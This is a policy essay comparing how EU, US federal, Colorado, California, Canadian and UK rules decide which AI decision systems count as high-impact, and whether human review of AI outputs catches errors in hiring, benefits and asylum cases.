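The argument for treating whole contexts as high-impact is that errors there are usually grave. A wrong decision about parole, surgery or a family's only income does more damage than a wrong film recommendation. This is hard to dispute as a claim about averages, but it doesn't show that every task in a hospital or a court has high stakes. It therefore supports a presumption that these contexts are high-impact better than a rule without exceptions.

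The argument also depends on the assumption that the people affected cannot easily protect themselves. A benefit claimant cannot switch to another benefits office the way a shopper who dislikes one website's recommendations can switch to another site, and she may not even know that there is a decision to challenge. OMB notes that AI can create risks when it "silently declines to take an action", as when a system never forwards an application to the person who could have approved it. The assumption is strongest for public services and weaker for services like credit, where a rejected borrower can sometimes try another bank.

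The last premise is that organisations have reasons to under-classify their own systems. In the earlier eviction example, a caseworker's review cost $25 per decision and saved $200, but the landlord paid the cost and much of the savings went to tenants. A landlord who looked only at its own budget could easily decide that the system was low-impact. The evidence for this premise is mostly about incentives. The Canadian insurance model that scored three points below the threshold for peer review fits the premise, but nothing in its assessment proves that staff aimed for a low score.

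If all three premises hold, a wrong classification harms people who did not make it and cannot easily correct it. A high-impact default helps because the safeguards apply unless an organisation gives a reason, on record, for avoiding them. This works only if someone checks those reasons, because otherwise officials can classify their systems almost as freely as they could without the default.

Rule-makers have closed some obvious ways to get around a list. Adding a human sign-off does not take a system off the European list, and an American use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it. To prevent companies from avoiding the EU rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, the European Commission proposes to judge the parts together if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together.

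A system's intended purpose is harder to police because, in the EU, the supplier defines it. A supplier can describe its product as a general assistant and leave hiring out of the documentation. A customer who then turns the product into a recruitment system takes on the supplier's duties, despite knowing less about how the system works. Under the 2026 amendments, an original supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to hand over its technical documentation.

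### Objections to lists

Lists of high-impact uses go out of date. The 2026 amendments added no uses to Annex III, although AI had changed a great deal since lawmakers agreed the list, according to *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. The Commission can add uses without a new act of parliament, but only within the eight existing areas. It must also show that a new use poses at least as much risk as those already listed, under the provision reproduced in Springlex's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*. OMB can rewrite its memorandum at any time, so it can add or drop categories more quickly than the Commission can.

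A list of high-impact purposes goes out of date more slowly than a list of technologies. "Recruitment", for example, covers both a scoring formula from 2010 and an agent that interviews candidates in 2026. The list is more likely to be incomplete when people start using AI for a kind of decision that nobody used to automate.

Critics also object that lists cover trivial tasks. One example of a high-risk system on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page is a system that finds selected people, such as public figures, in a media archive by their faces or voices. A broadcaster looking for old footage of a prime minister is unlikely to cause anyone serious harm. EU lawmakers limited this problem by listing particular uses within each area, so most AI systems in a school or a bank are not treated as high-risk.

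A written rebuttal deals with much of the rest but takes staff time. If each one costs $500, preventing one wrongful eviction with a loss of $40,000 would pay for 80 of them. The larger problem may be quality, since someone who has to write 80 rebuttals will probably start copying them. OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, which reduces the repetition but also makes it easier to include an unusual use that should have been reviewed separately.

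The more serious objection is that a closed list leaves out some tasks with grave consequences. The European Commission gives an example, though it does not present it as a problem. An AI system that scores an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk, but not when the individual is a company's owner backing a loan to the company, because the company is the main beneficiary. A baker who pledges her house for her bakery's loan could lose the house because of a faulty score, but the list's creditworthiness entry would not cover the system. A private landlord's system for choosing whom to evict is not on the list either.

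Adding a general definition, like the one OMB uses for federal agencies, would catch both cases but make the law less predictable. A company that faces fines needs to know before it launches a product whether the rules apply, and lawyers can argue for years about what "significant effect" means. Even the existing list has proved hard to interpret. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, in May, and the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. A vague definition does less harm in a government's instructions to its own agencies, which can ask what the instructions mean and change course, than in a law that punishes private companies.

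### Three hard cases

Neither list covers a hospital scheduling tool that only assigns rooms and sends reminders, where an error wastes a morning. If the tool also ranks patients waiting for a scan by predicted urgency, an error could delay the scan of a man with an early tumour by six weeks. In a US veterans' hospital, OMB presumes that prediction to be high-impact because it is a risk assessment of a patient. OMB's requirements apply to a particular AI function, not the whole computer system, so the hospital can add safeguards to the ranking without changing the reminders.

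The result in the EU is less certain. The Act covers triage of emergency patients, but a queue for routine scans is not an emergency service. The entry on public benefits concerns who is eligible for a service, and everyone in the queue is eligible. The ranking software might still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment. A hospital that checked only the Annex III list could therefore miss a use that might lead to a patient's death.

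Suppose a woman at an asylum interview says that soldiers took her brother-in-law, and an AI tool translates this as "brother". Her written application says she has no brothers, so the officer concludes that she is lying. She can't read the English transcript and the officer doesn't understand her language, so neither can spot the error. OMB's presumption fits this case closely, since it covers translation in "an interaction that directly informs an agency decision or action".

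The EU list does not mention translation, but it includes AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications, which could cover a tool built for asylum interviews. The authority's supplier might argue that translation is exempt because it is only preparatory, and the Act's preamble does give the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task. An interview seems different, because the applicant's account may be the main evidence. The European Commission would also deny the exemption to a component whose output materially influences the examination of an individual case. A translated account should meet that test if the officer relies on it to decide whether to believe the applicant.

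*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) describes a hypothetical employer who receives an AI-generated score rating an applicant as emotionally unstable. The score comes either from brain signals recorded by a wearable device or from the applicant's writing and old posts. The score and its effect on the applicant are the same in both cases, but different laws may apply.

The European list covers this example fairly well, because it includes recruitment whatever data the system uses. The brain-signal version might also count as emotion recognition, most of which the Act bans in workplaces. The list has a gap when the user is a private landlord. Software that detects anger in a prospective tenant's emails is probably not on the list, although software that detects it in her recorded phone call is, because emotion recognition from biometric data such as a voice is high-risk in any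 setting. OMB has no category for mental states, so a federal use would have to fall under another heading, such as employment or immigration.

Horiuchi proposes rules that apply whenever technology produces a claim about an identifiable person's mind, whatever the source. Seven questions then determine the tier. An employer would face a presumptive ban for scoring applicants' mental health in secret, or for telling them about the test but giving them no other way to get the job. If applicants had a real alternative, the employer could use the score under the strictest of three tiers, which requires validation for that use, independent review and a person with authority to depart from the score.

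Nobody has tested this scheme in practice, and Horiuchi does not claim its thresholds are scientifically calibrated. The case for covering text as well as brain signals does not depend on text being a good guide to the mind. In a study by Peters and Matz that Horiuchi cites, two GPT models estimated personality traits from Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated on average at 0.29 with people's own questionnaire answers. That accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. An employer who rejected applicants on such estimates would turn away many for traits they do not have.

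## How much of the decision the AI must supply

An AI system's assessment of a job applicant does her no harm if nobody acts on it. Most schemes therefore apply their safeguards only if the stakes are high enough and the AI contributes enough to the outcome. Rule-makers disagree widely about how much the AI must contribute, and their answers determine whether any special duties apply to a system that only advises a person.

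### From "solely automated" to "supports a decision"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the narrowest of the main tests. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Read literally, it would let a bank avoid the restriction by having a clerk sign each automated refusal. European data protection regulators have said in guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

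In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the test in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it. A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a person at the lender makes the final decision.

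California's new rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

OMB's test for US federal agencies is somewhat broader. It covers uses where AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision, even if a person takes part. The wording allows for a decision with two principal bases, such as a risk score and an interview.

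Colorado's test is broader still, although the state has narrowed it. Its 2024 AI law covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which meant that the system assisted the decision and could alter it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced that law in May, before it took effect. The new duties start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the new law, the output must "materially influence" the decision, which means it must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options.

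The EU's AI Act exempts listed systems from its high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, including those "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under Article 6(3), a system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. Suppliers cannot exempt a system that profiles people, so a tool that scores job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter carefully checks its scores.

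Canada's test is the broadest. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision. It excludes only clerical steps, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every box, and rules that need no judgement, such as a legal minimum age.

### How review can cancel the duty to review

When a rule's threshold depends on human involvement, adding the human oversight it requires can put the use below the threshold. Suppose a federal benefits office has an AI system that recommends which claims to refuse. OMB presumes the use to be high-impact, so the office must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. The office assigns a caseworker to examine the evidence before every refusal. It can then argue that the caseworker's judgement, not the AI's output, is the principal basis for each decision. If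 that is right, the use is no longer high-impact, and OMB's rule no longer requires the caseworker's review.

This makes some sense, because the office must keep the caseworker's review to keep the exemption. Without it, the AI's output would again be a principal basis for the decision, and the use would return to the high-impact tier. But the high-impact rules no longer require the office to show that she still reads the files or to apply the other safeguards, which can detect problems she can't. If the system left part-time work out of every tenth summary, a test on several thousand claims would reveal the pattern. The caseworker sees one claim at a time, so she might correct a single odd omission without recognizing the pattern.

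California's exclusion for human involvement creates the same circularity. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado has no such blanket exclusion, but a company whose staff independently review every output and the underlying information might still argue that the system does not materially influence the outcome. Colorado's law gives people a right to human review after an adverse decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The effect there is milder, because anyone who loses that right on these grounds has already had a person judge their case independently.

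### The federal hiring memo

The most detailed official attempt to apply the principal-basis test concerns recruitment. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) advised US agencies on 27 August as director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. He writes that human oversight does not "by itself" exempt a use. But if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the AI's output "generally does not serve as a principal basis", because the official's own work justifies the decision.

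Suppose 400 people apply for a federal job and an AI résumé screener marks 300 as lacking the minimum qualifications, with a short reason for each. In one office, a personnel specialist reads the reasons and approves the list at 20 seconds per applicant, which takes 100 minutes. The file on each rejected applicant repeats the AI's reason. In another office, the specialist compares each of the 300 applications with the job's requirements and records which document shows the missing qualification. At six minutes each, this takes 30 hours.

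OPM presumes that both offices' use of AI is high-impact. The first office can't rebut the presumption, because Kupor treats a recorded reason that "merely restates" the AI's as a sign that the AI supplied the justification. The second generally can, if it documents its procedure for the chief AI officer. The software and the applicants are identical in both offices, so nobody could classify the use by examining the software.

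So the exemption goes to the office that saves the least time. The memo is meant to speed up hiring, and the government's target is an average of 80 days. An agency under that pressure has a reason to describe the second procedure but follow the first. Kupor partly anticipates this by telling agencies to treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice approve outputs without independent review, and to reconsider the classification if an audit shows that the review isn't working as documented. OPM also plans to cover AI in its oversight of agencies' hiring. Still, the exemption depends on a description that the agency writes itself, and Kupor supplies model wording and checkboxes for it.

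Ranking is harder to classify. According to Kupor, an AI-generated score is typically not a principal basis if an official can trace it to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, confirm that the plan yields that score, and certify it. A score probably is a principal basis if no official can retrace it, or if the AI is the only scorer and gives no reviewable basis for it. If the AI ranks all 400 applicants and the specialist carefully reads the top 20, her review may justify her choice among those 20, but the ranking is her only reason for passing over the other 380. To claim the exemption for the whole process, the agency would have to verify those 380 scores too.

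Even when a use is exempt, agencies must check that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly, that its steps are accessible to disabled applicants, and that people can ask for reconsideration if the agency finds them ineligible. These duties come from existing personnel and privacy rules. The memo creates no rights for applicants, and OMB's memorandum prevails where the two conflict.

The table shows how the main tests would treat the two offices if each applied to them.

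| Test | Specialist approves the AI's list | Specialist reads every application |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: solely automated | Probably covered | Not covered |
| California: substantially replaces | Covered | Not covered |
| US federal: a principal basis | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Colorado: materially influences | Covered | Depends on proof of independent judgement |
| EU AI Act: listed use that profiles people | Covered | Covered |
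| Canada: makes or supports | Covered | Covered |

### Justifying a decision and causing it

The federal test, from OPM, depends mainly on what justifies the decision, which an official can show with a well-documented file, while Colorado's depends on whether the AI's output affected the outcome. The two tests can give different results because a specialist who sees the label "unqualified" may search the application for a gap, find a real one and cite it correctly, even though she would have passed the same applicant without the label.

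An agency could measure this effect by dividing, say, 2,000 applications at random and having specialists judge half with the AI's output and half without it. If they rejected 400 of the 1,000 they judged without the output and 550 of the 1,000 they judged with it, the output would have led to about 150 extra rejections, even if every file contained a reason from the applicant's own documents. Kupor does make it a condition that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents alone, but he leaves agencies to work out how to establish this. Such a comparison would be the most direct way.

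An applicant can't run such an experiment, and she usually doesn't know what was on the recruiter's screen. Colorado's officials have therefore put the burden of proof on the organisation. Their August draft would presume that the AI had influenced the decision if a recruiter looked at a ranked list and hired from the top of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. An October draft applied the presumption if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it.

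Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who reached the same answer as the AI for her own reasons would trigger it, and a more accurate tool would trigger it more often. Crenshaw also argued that companies would have less reason to pay for human review if that review did not exempt them from the law.

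The point about causation is correct, since an AI and a recruiter who are each right 90% of the time and never confer will still agree in most cases. But the presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the employer has nearly all of it. The argument about incentives is weaker. The October draft let a company rebut the presumption by showing independent review of substantial information, a provision Crenshaw welcomed, so a company that wanted to do so would have had a reason to pay for good review and keep records of it.

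According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November. As Staney describes them, the state presumes that the AI influenced a decision if it produced a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. The first office in the example, at 20 seconds per applicant, would have little such evidence.

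The law still has a large gap, because it excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. Canada's directive rightly covers such summaries, since one that omits a three-year job can lead to a rejection, just as a low score can. So could a translation error in an interview, such as the one about the asylum seeker's brother-in-law in the previous section. A tool that gives no explicit verdict leaves the decision to the reader only if the reader also has the original and uses it. Colorado's lawmakers seem to have assumed that the lack of a verdict was enough.

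### What agencies did with the test

Federal agencies' yearly inventories of their AI uses show how they have applied the principal-basis test. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies labelled 445 high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, nearly half. The figures exclude the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

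Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new class, for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has judged not to be. Many agencies explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies rebutted the presumption for at least about a fifth of the uses on OMB's list, and the share is higher if some of the 445 high-impact uses qualified under the general definition instead. The presumption is therefore fairly easy to rebut, though the inventory alone can't show how many of the 110 rebuttals were wrong.

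The high-impact share was 12.3% in 2025, down from 16.5% for rights- and safety-impacting uses in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The two years are hard to compare. The 2024 memorandum also had a principal-basis test in its definitions, but its lists of presumed uses covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is a lower threshold. The mix of uses also changed. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and almost none of them were high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so its reporting accounts for roughly two fifths of the fall.

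Brookings provides better evidence by following the same uses from one year to the next, matching more than 1,000 of them by agency and name. Of those labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact in 2025 and 32 lost their special status. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained special status, including some in medical billing and diagnosis.

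A tool that triages threats shows what is wrong with that reason. An agent presumably investigates before anyone makes an arrest, so the AI's ranking does not justify the arrest. But the ranking influences which threats an agent looks at first. If it puts a real threat at the bottom, the resulting harm comes from a ranking that nobody recorded as a decision.

More labels changed in April 2026, when the minimum safeguards became binding on high-impact uses. FedScoop reported that several agencies altered their inventories around that time, adding detail and in some cases removing the high-impact label. The deadline may have prompted agencies to correct old mistakes, or some may have removed the label to avoid the required work. The timing fits both explanations, and OMB's test makes them hard for outsiders to tell apart.

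The Small Business Administration (SBA) lends to small firms and guarantees their loans. In September 2026 its inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI and had not convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general singled out a pilot programme to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans, which was missing from the SBA's inventory. The programme's model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general believed this use was high-impact, but the SBA's managers said it was not.

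Fraud detection for federal loans is on OMB's list, so the managers needed a written determination rather than just an opinion. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already criticised the SBA for "not consistently" following the reporting requirements. The SBA has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Colorado's law would not cover a similar private-sector tool because it excludes technology for fraud prevention, even though a borrower whom a model wrongly flags may lose her loan.

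### Whether a broader test would be better

Wirtschafter calls the principal-basis test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thinks the test confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She told FedScoop that high-impact systems often inform a person's decision, and that it "can be really hard to tell" whether the output is a principal basis. She finds it much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

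Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the hiring memo's clear instructions but objected to its treatment of applicant screening. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he said that an AI system could assess candidates, summarise their applications and recommend some of them, greatly influencing who gets the job, and still be exempt from the minimum safeguards. He describes the memo's effect fairly, although Kupor grants the exemption only if an official also reviews the underlying application.

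Defenders of a narrow test reply that a broad one wastes effort on harmless uses of AI. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. An official who drafts a job advertisement with a chatbot and then rewrites it puts no applicant at risk, so an impact assessment would only delay the advertisement. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that even Colorado's threshold was too low and could disrupt routine business, and preferred one closer to California's. The size of the burden is unclear. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses.

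The job advertisement is a good reason not to treat every use of AI in a personnel office as high-impact, but it gives little support to the principal-basis test. The advertisement decides nothing about any applicant, so the test of consequence already exempts it. The only other uses that a narrow influence test exempts are high-stakes ones in which the AI advises an official. Its defenders therefore have to show that officials reliably catch the AI's mistakes. *Automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a reason to doubt that they do.

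Canada uses a broad test to decide which systems its rules cover, then uses impact levels to set how much each department must do. The drawback is that staff must complete the long assessment questionnaire even for a low-impact system.

OMB could also keep the principal-basis test but use it only to determine how much human review a decision needs before it takes effect. Agencies would have to test and monitor any AI that informs a decision on the presumed list. A careful caseworker would still reduce the need for further human review, but her work would no longer exempt the agency from checking whether the system omits part-time jobs from its summaries.

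## What counts as qualified human review, and whether it works

A reviewer can correct an AI system's mistakes only if she can find them. Both personnel specialists in the federal hiring example had the power to reject the AI screener's list. But the one who spent 20 seconds on each applicant read only the AI's reasons, so she could not tell when a reason was false.

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a woman's claim for a housing benefit because her income is too high. The caseworker who reviews the recommendation needs to know the rules of the benefit and the mistakes the system tends to make. She needs to see the payslips themselves, because a summary that counts one payslip twice will look just like a correct one. She also needs enough time to add up the figures, and she must be free to approve the claim even if her manager would rather she followed the system. Someone must also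 be accountable for the result, usually the caseworker for her judgement and her employer for the conditions in which she made it.

A *qualified reviewer* therefore needs competence, access to the underlying record, time, authority and a clear share of the responsibility. Strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. A caseworker with twenty years' experience and full authority still can't spot the double-counted payslip if she sees only the summary.

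### The wording in Europe, Britain and California

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight mainly as a matter of product design. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

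Neither article generally requires a person to examine each output before it takes effect. Oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so for some high-risk systems a supervisor with a dashboard and a stop button might be enough. Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still give in to it.

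Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, and replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards. An organisation that makes such a decision must inform the person and let her make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

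The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it lets a minister do so by regulation. It requires less of the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never did.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has proposed fuller criteria for everyone else in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, should consider the data behind the decision, and should have the discretion to change it. The reviewer must do this for every decision before it affects the person, and the organisation should keep a record of the reviewer's part. Designing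 the system doesn't count as human involvement. Ad hoc spot checks don't count either, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions will inform a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026). On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming.

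California's rules set the three conditions for human involvement described in the previous section (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025). The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), but businesses have another year to comply with the part on automated decisions.

An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency dropped this wording to simplify the rules for businesses. The agency also dropped a passage in the risk assessment rules on evaluating the need for human involvement.

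| Condition | EU AI Act | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understands the system and can interpret its output | Trained to understand logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Underlying record | Not mentioned | Considers the relevant data and factors | Analyses other relevant information |
| Time | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | Not mentioned |
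| Authority | Can disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system | Can alter the decision | Can make or change the decision |
| Responsibility | Deployer assigns the overseers | Organisation should record the reviewer's part | Not in the definition |

None of the three sets a minimum time for each case, although time is what a busy office is most likely to cut. Neither California's exemption nor the British test requires anyone to provide review, and the ICO says employers may choose between meaningful human involvement and the safeguards. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that this leaves the guidance covering "an extremely narrow area". A poor reviewer can therefore do more damage than no reviewer if her presence persuades everyone that the safeguards don't apply.

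### Before the decision, after it, or from a distance

Human review before a decision takes effect can prevent harm. It suits evictions and other decisions that are hard to undo, but it makes everyone wait longer for a decision.

Reviewing decisions only on appeal costs less than reviewing all of them, because few people appeal. It also lets the appellant supply facts that the system didn't have. But the harm continues until the appeal is decided. Even so, California doesn't require a business to let people opt out of automated decisions if it offers a qualifying appeal to a human.

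Spot checks can't replace individual review, as the ICO says, but they can reveal patterns that individual review misses. If a benefits office makes 3,000 refusals a month and 5% are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of the 150 errors. Correcting those leaves 135 people without their money. But if ten of the 15 involve part-time work, the office has found a fault it can search for in every other file.

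The power to stop the system at any time limits the damage from a sudden failure, such as an update that suspends thousands of payments overnight. It does little about a system that wrongly refuses one claim in twenty every day, because nothing unusual happens to prompt anyone to stop it.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match such arrangements to risk, much as Singapore's framework does. This is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time, but it assumes that closer involvement makes decisions safer. Whether it does depends on how well the reviewers perform.

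An organisation's description of its own review can also be hard to verify. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The CNIL, the French regulator, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers six years earlier. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the case concerned automated systems that deactivated drivers' accounts. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews. The timing of such a review matters a great deal to drivers who live on their fares, since it could come before their accounts close or several weeks later.

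### What sends a case to a reviewer

*Escalation* means routing a case from automated handling to a qualified reviewer when something triggers it. Each trigger has its own blind spot.

| Trigger | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Every case | Errors that reviewers overlook because they have too many files |
| Adverse outcomes only | Approvals that harm someone else, and people left waiting without a formal refusal |
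| Low confidence | Errors about which the system is confident |
| Unusual cases | Errors in files that look ordinary |
| The person's request | People who don't know about the error or can't pursue it |

Reviewing only adverse outcomes saves a lot of work, since most offices approve more claims than they refuse. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a strict version of this idea to humanitarian aid. Its model, so far trained only on synthetic data, ranks households in a queue for a human reviewer but may not reject anyone. If there is only enough aid money for 1,000 households, though, the household ranked 1,001st gets nothing, even though no person or machine has refused it. An office with a fixed budget should therefore treat a low rank as an adverse outcome and have someone review cases on both sides of the cut-off.

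A confidence trigger leaves some errors unreviewed, even though it seems to send reviewers to the cases where they can do the most good. Suppose the benefits office reviews the 600 refusals about which its system is least confident, and these contain 90 of the 150 errors. The other 60 errors are among the 2,400 refusals that nobody reviews, so hiring better reviewers or giving them more time won't help the people affected.

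Confident errors are also likely to share a cause. If clerks rarely recorded part-time work in the files used to train the system, it may confidently misclassify every part-time worker. These workers' files would also look ordinary, so a trigger for unusual cases would miss them too. To find these errors, the office would have to draw a random sample from the cases the system rates as easy. On these figures, a monthly sample of 120 would contain only about three errors, but a pattern could become visible over six months.

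Review at the claimant's request can catch an error the AI made with high confidence, because she knows she works part-time. It works only if she hears about the decision, understands the reason for it and has the energy to complain. If one wronged claimant in ten appeals, as in the earlier example, 135 of the 150 errors stand.

No trigger covers all of these gaps. For serious and irreversible decisions, reviewing every adverse outcome plus a random sample of the rest leaves the fewest errors unreviewed, but this combination also takes the most work.

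### The argument for mandatory review, in one office

Supporters of mandatory review assume that reviewers catch enough of the system's errors and add few of their own, and that the benefit exceeds the cost and delay. Invented numbers for the benefits office show how much the case for review depends on each assumption.

The office reviews all 3,000 refusals. Its caseworkers catch 90 (60%) of the 150 wrong ones, but they also wrongly reverse 57 (2%) of the 2,850 correct ones. The number of wrong decisions therefore falls from 150 to 117, made up of 60 original errors and 57 new ones. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month, which would occupy about seven full-time staff. This works out to about 30 hours of review for each of the 33 wrong decisions avoided on net.

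Review can be worthwhile despite this seemingly poor return, because the two kinds of error don't do equal harm. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $1,500, a wrongful payment costs the public $500 before someone notices, and an hour of a caseworker's time costs $40. Each month, review then saves claimants $135,000 and costs $28,500 in wrongful payments and $40,000 in wages, for a net gain of $66,500.

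If the office cuts the review time to two minutes, the caseworkers might keep reversing decisions based on a quick impression, or they might approve nearly everything.

| | 20 minutes | 2 minutes, quick impressions | 2 minutes, mostly approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 90 (60%) | 30 (20%) | 15 (10%) |
| Correct refusals reversed | 57 (2%) | 57 (2%) | 6 (0.2%) |
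| Wrong decisions after review | 117 | 177 | 141 |
| Net gain | $66,500 | $12,500 | $15,500 |

Caseworkers who act on quick impressions leave more wrong decisions than the system made alone. They wrongly reverse 57 correct decisions, so they would have to catch at least 38% of the system's errors to avoid increasing the total number of wrong decisions. The slower review costs ten times as much in wages but is still the best value, because wrongful refusals are so expensive. These results depend on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which very few offices measure.

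### How many errors reviewers catch

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). He also argued that such policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools.

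Later experiments mostly support his doubts about people's performance. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. People chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice, but chose the favoured group's candidates up to 90% of the time when the advice was biased. The participants had the authority to disagree and could read the résumés, so those two conditions weren't enough to prevent biased choices.

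Their advisers were simulated and no real job was at stake, but professionals didn't do much better in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests before fairness. Extra time won't lead reviewers to correct an output they don't regard as an error. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the system.

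The design of the review task also affects how well people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's labels on images. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong labels. An office that requires written justification for reversals but not for approvals may create the same effect. Paying participants for accuracy made no consistent difference, but participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably.

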